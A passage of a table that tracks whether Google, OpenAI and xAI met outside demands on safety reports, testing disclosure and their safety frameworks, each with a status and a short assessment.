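| Google | Parliamentarians: publish a timeline for future safety reports | No known timeline | – |
| Google | Parliamentarians: say who tests each model, and when | Partly met for Gemini 3: names but no dates | Timing |
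| Google | Future of Life Institute: disclose more about outside tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly met: findings without the testers' names | Timing, though the Code may explain it |
| OpenAI | Critics: publish a report on GPT-4.1 | Not met, though later coding models had reports | Timing for the results page of May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Adler: say clearly that it had withdrawn its promise on fine-tuned models | No known statement | – |
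| OpenAI | Tegmark: objected to a race to the bottom, which the clause on rivals allows | No known use of the clause; OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework without mentioning it | Unsupported |
| OpenAI | Future of Life Institute: rebuild its safety teams | Disputed: OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team | Unsupported |
| xAI | Future of Life Institute: publish test results in model cards | Met for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.5 | Timing |
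| xAI | Future of Life Institute: strengthen its draft framework | Partly met in August 2025, but xAI had removed its numerical limits by June 2026 | Timing for the 2025 version only |
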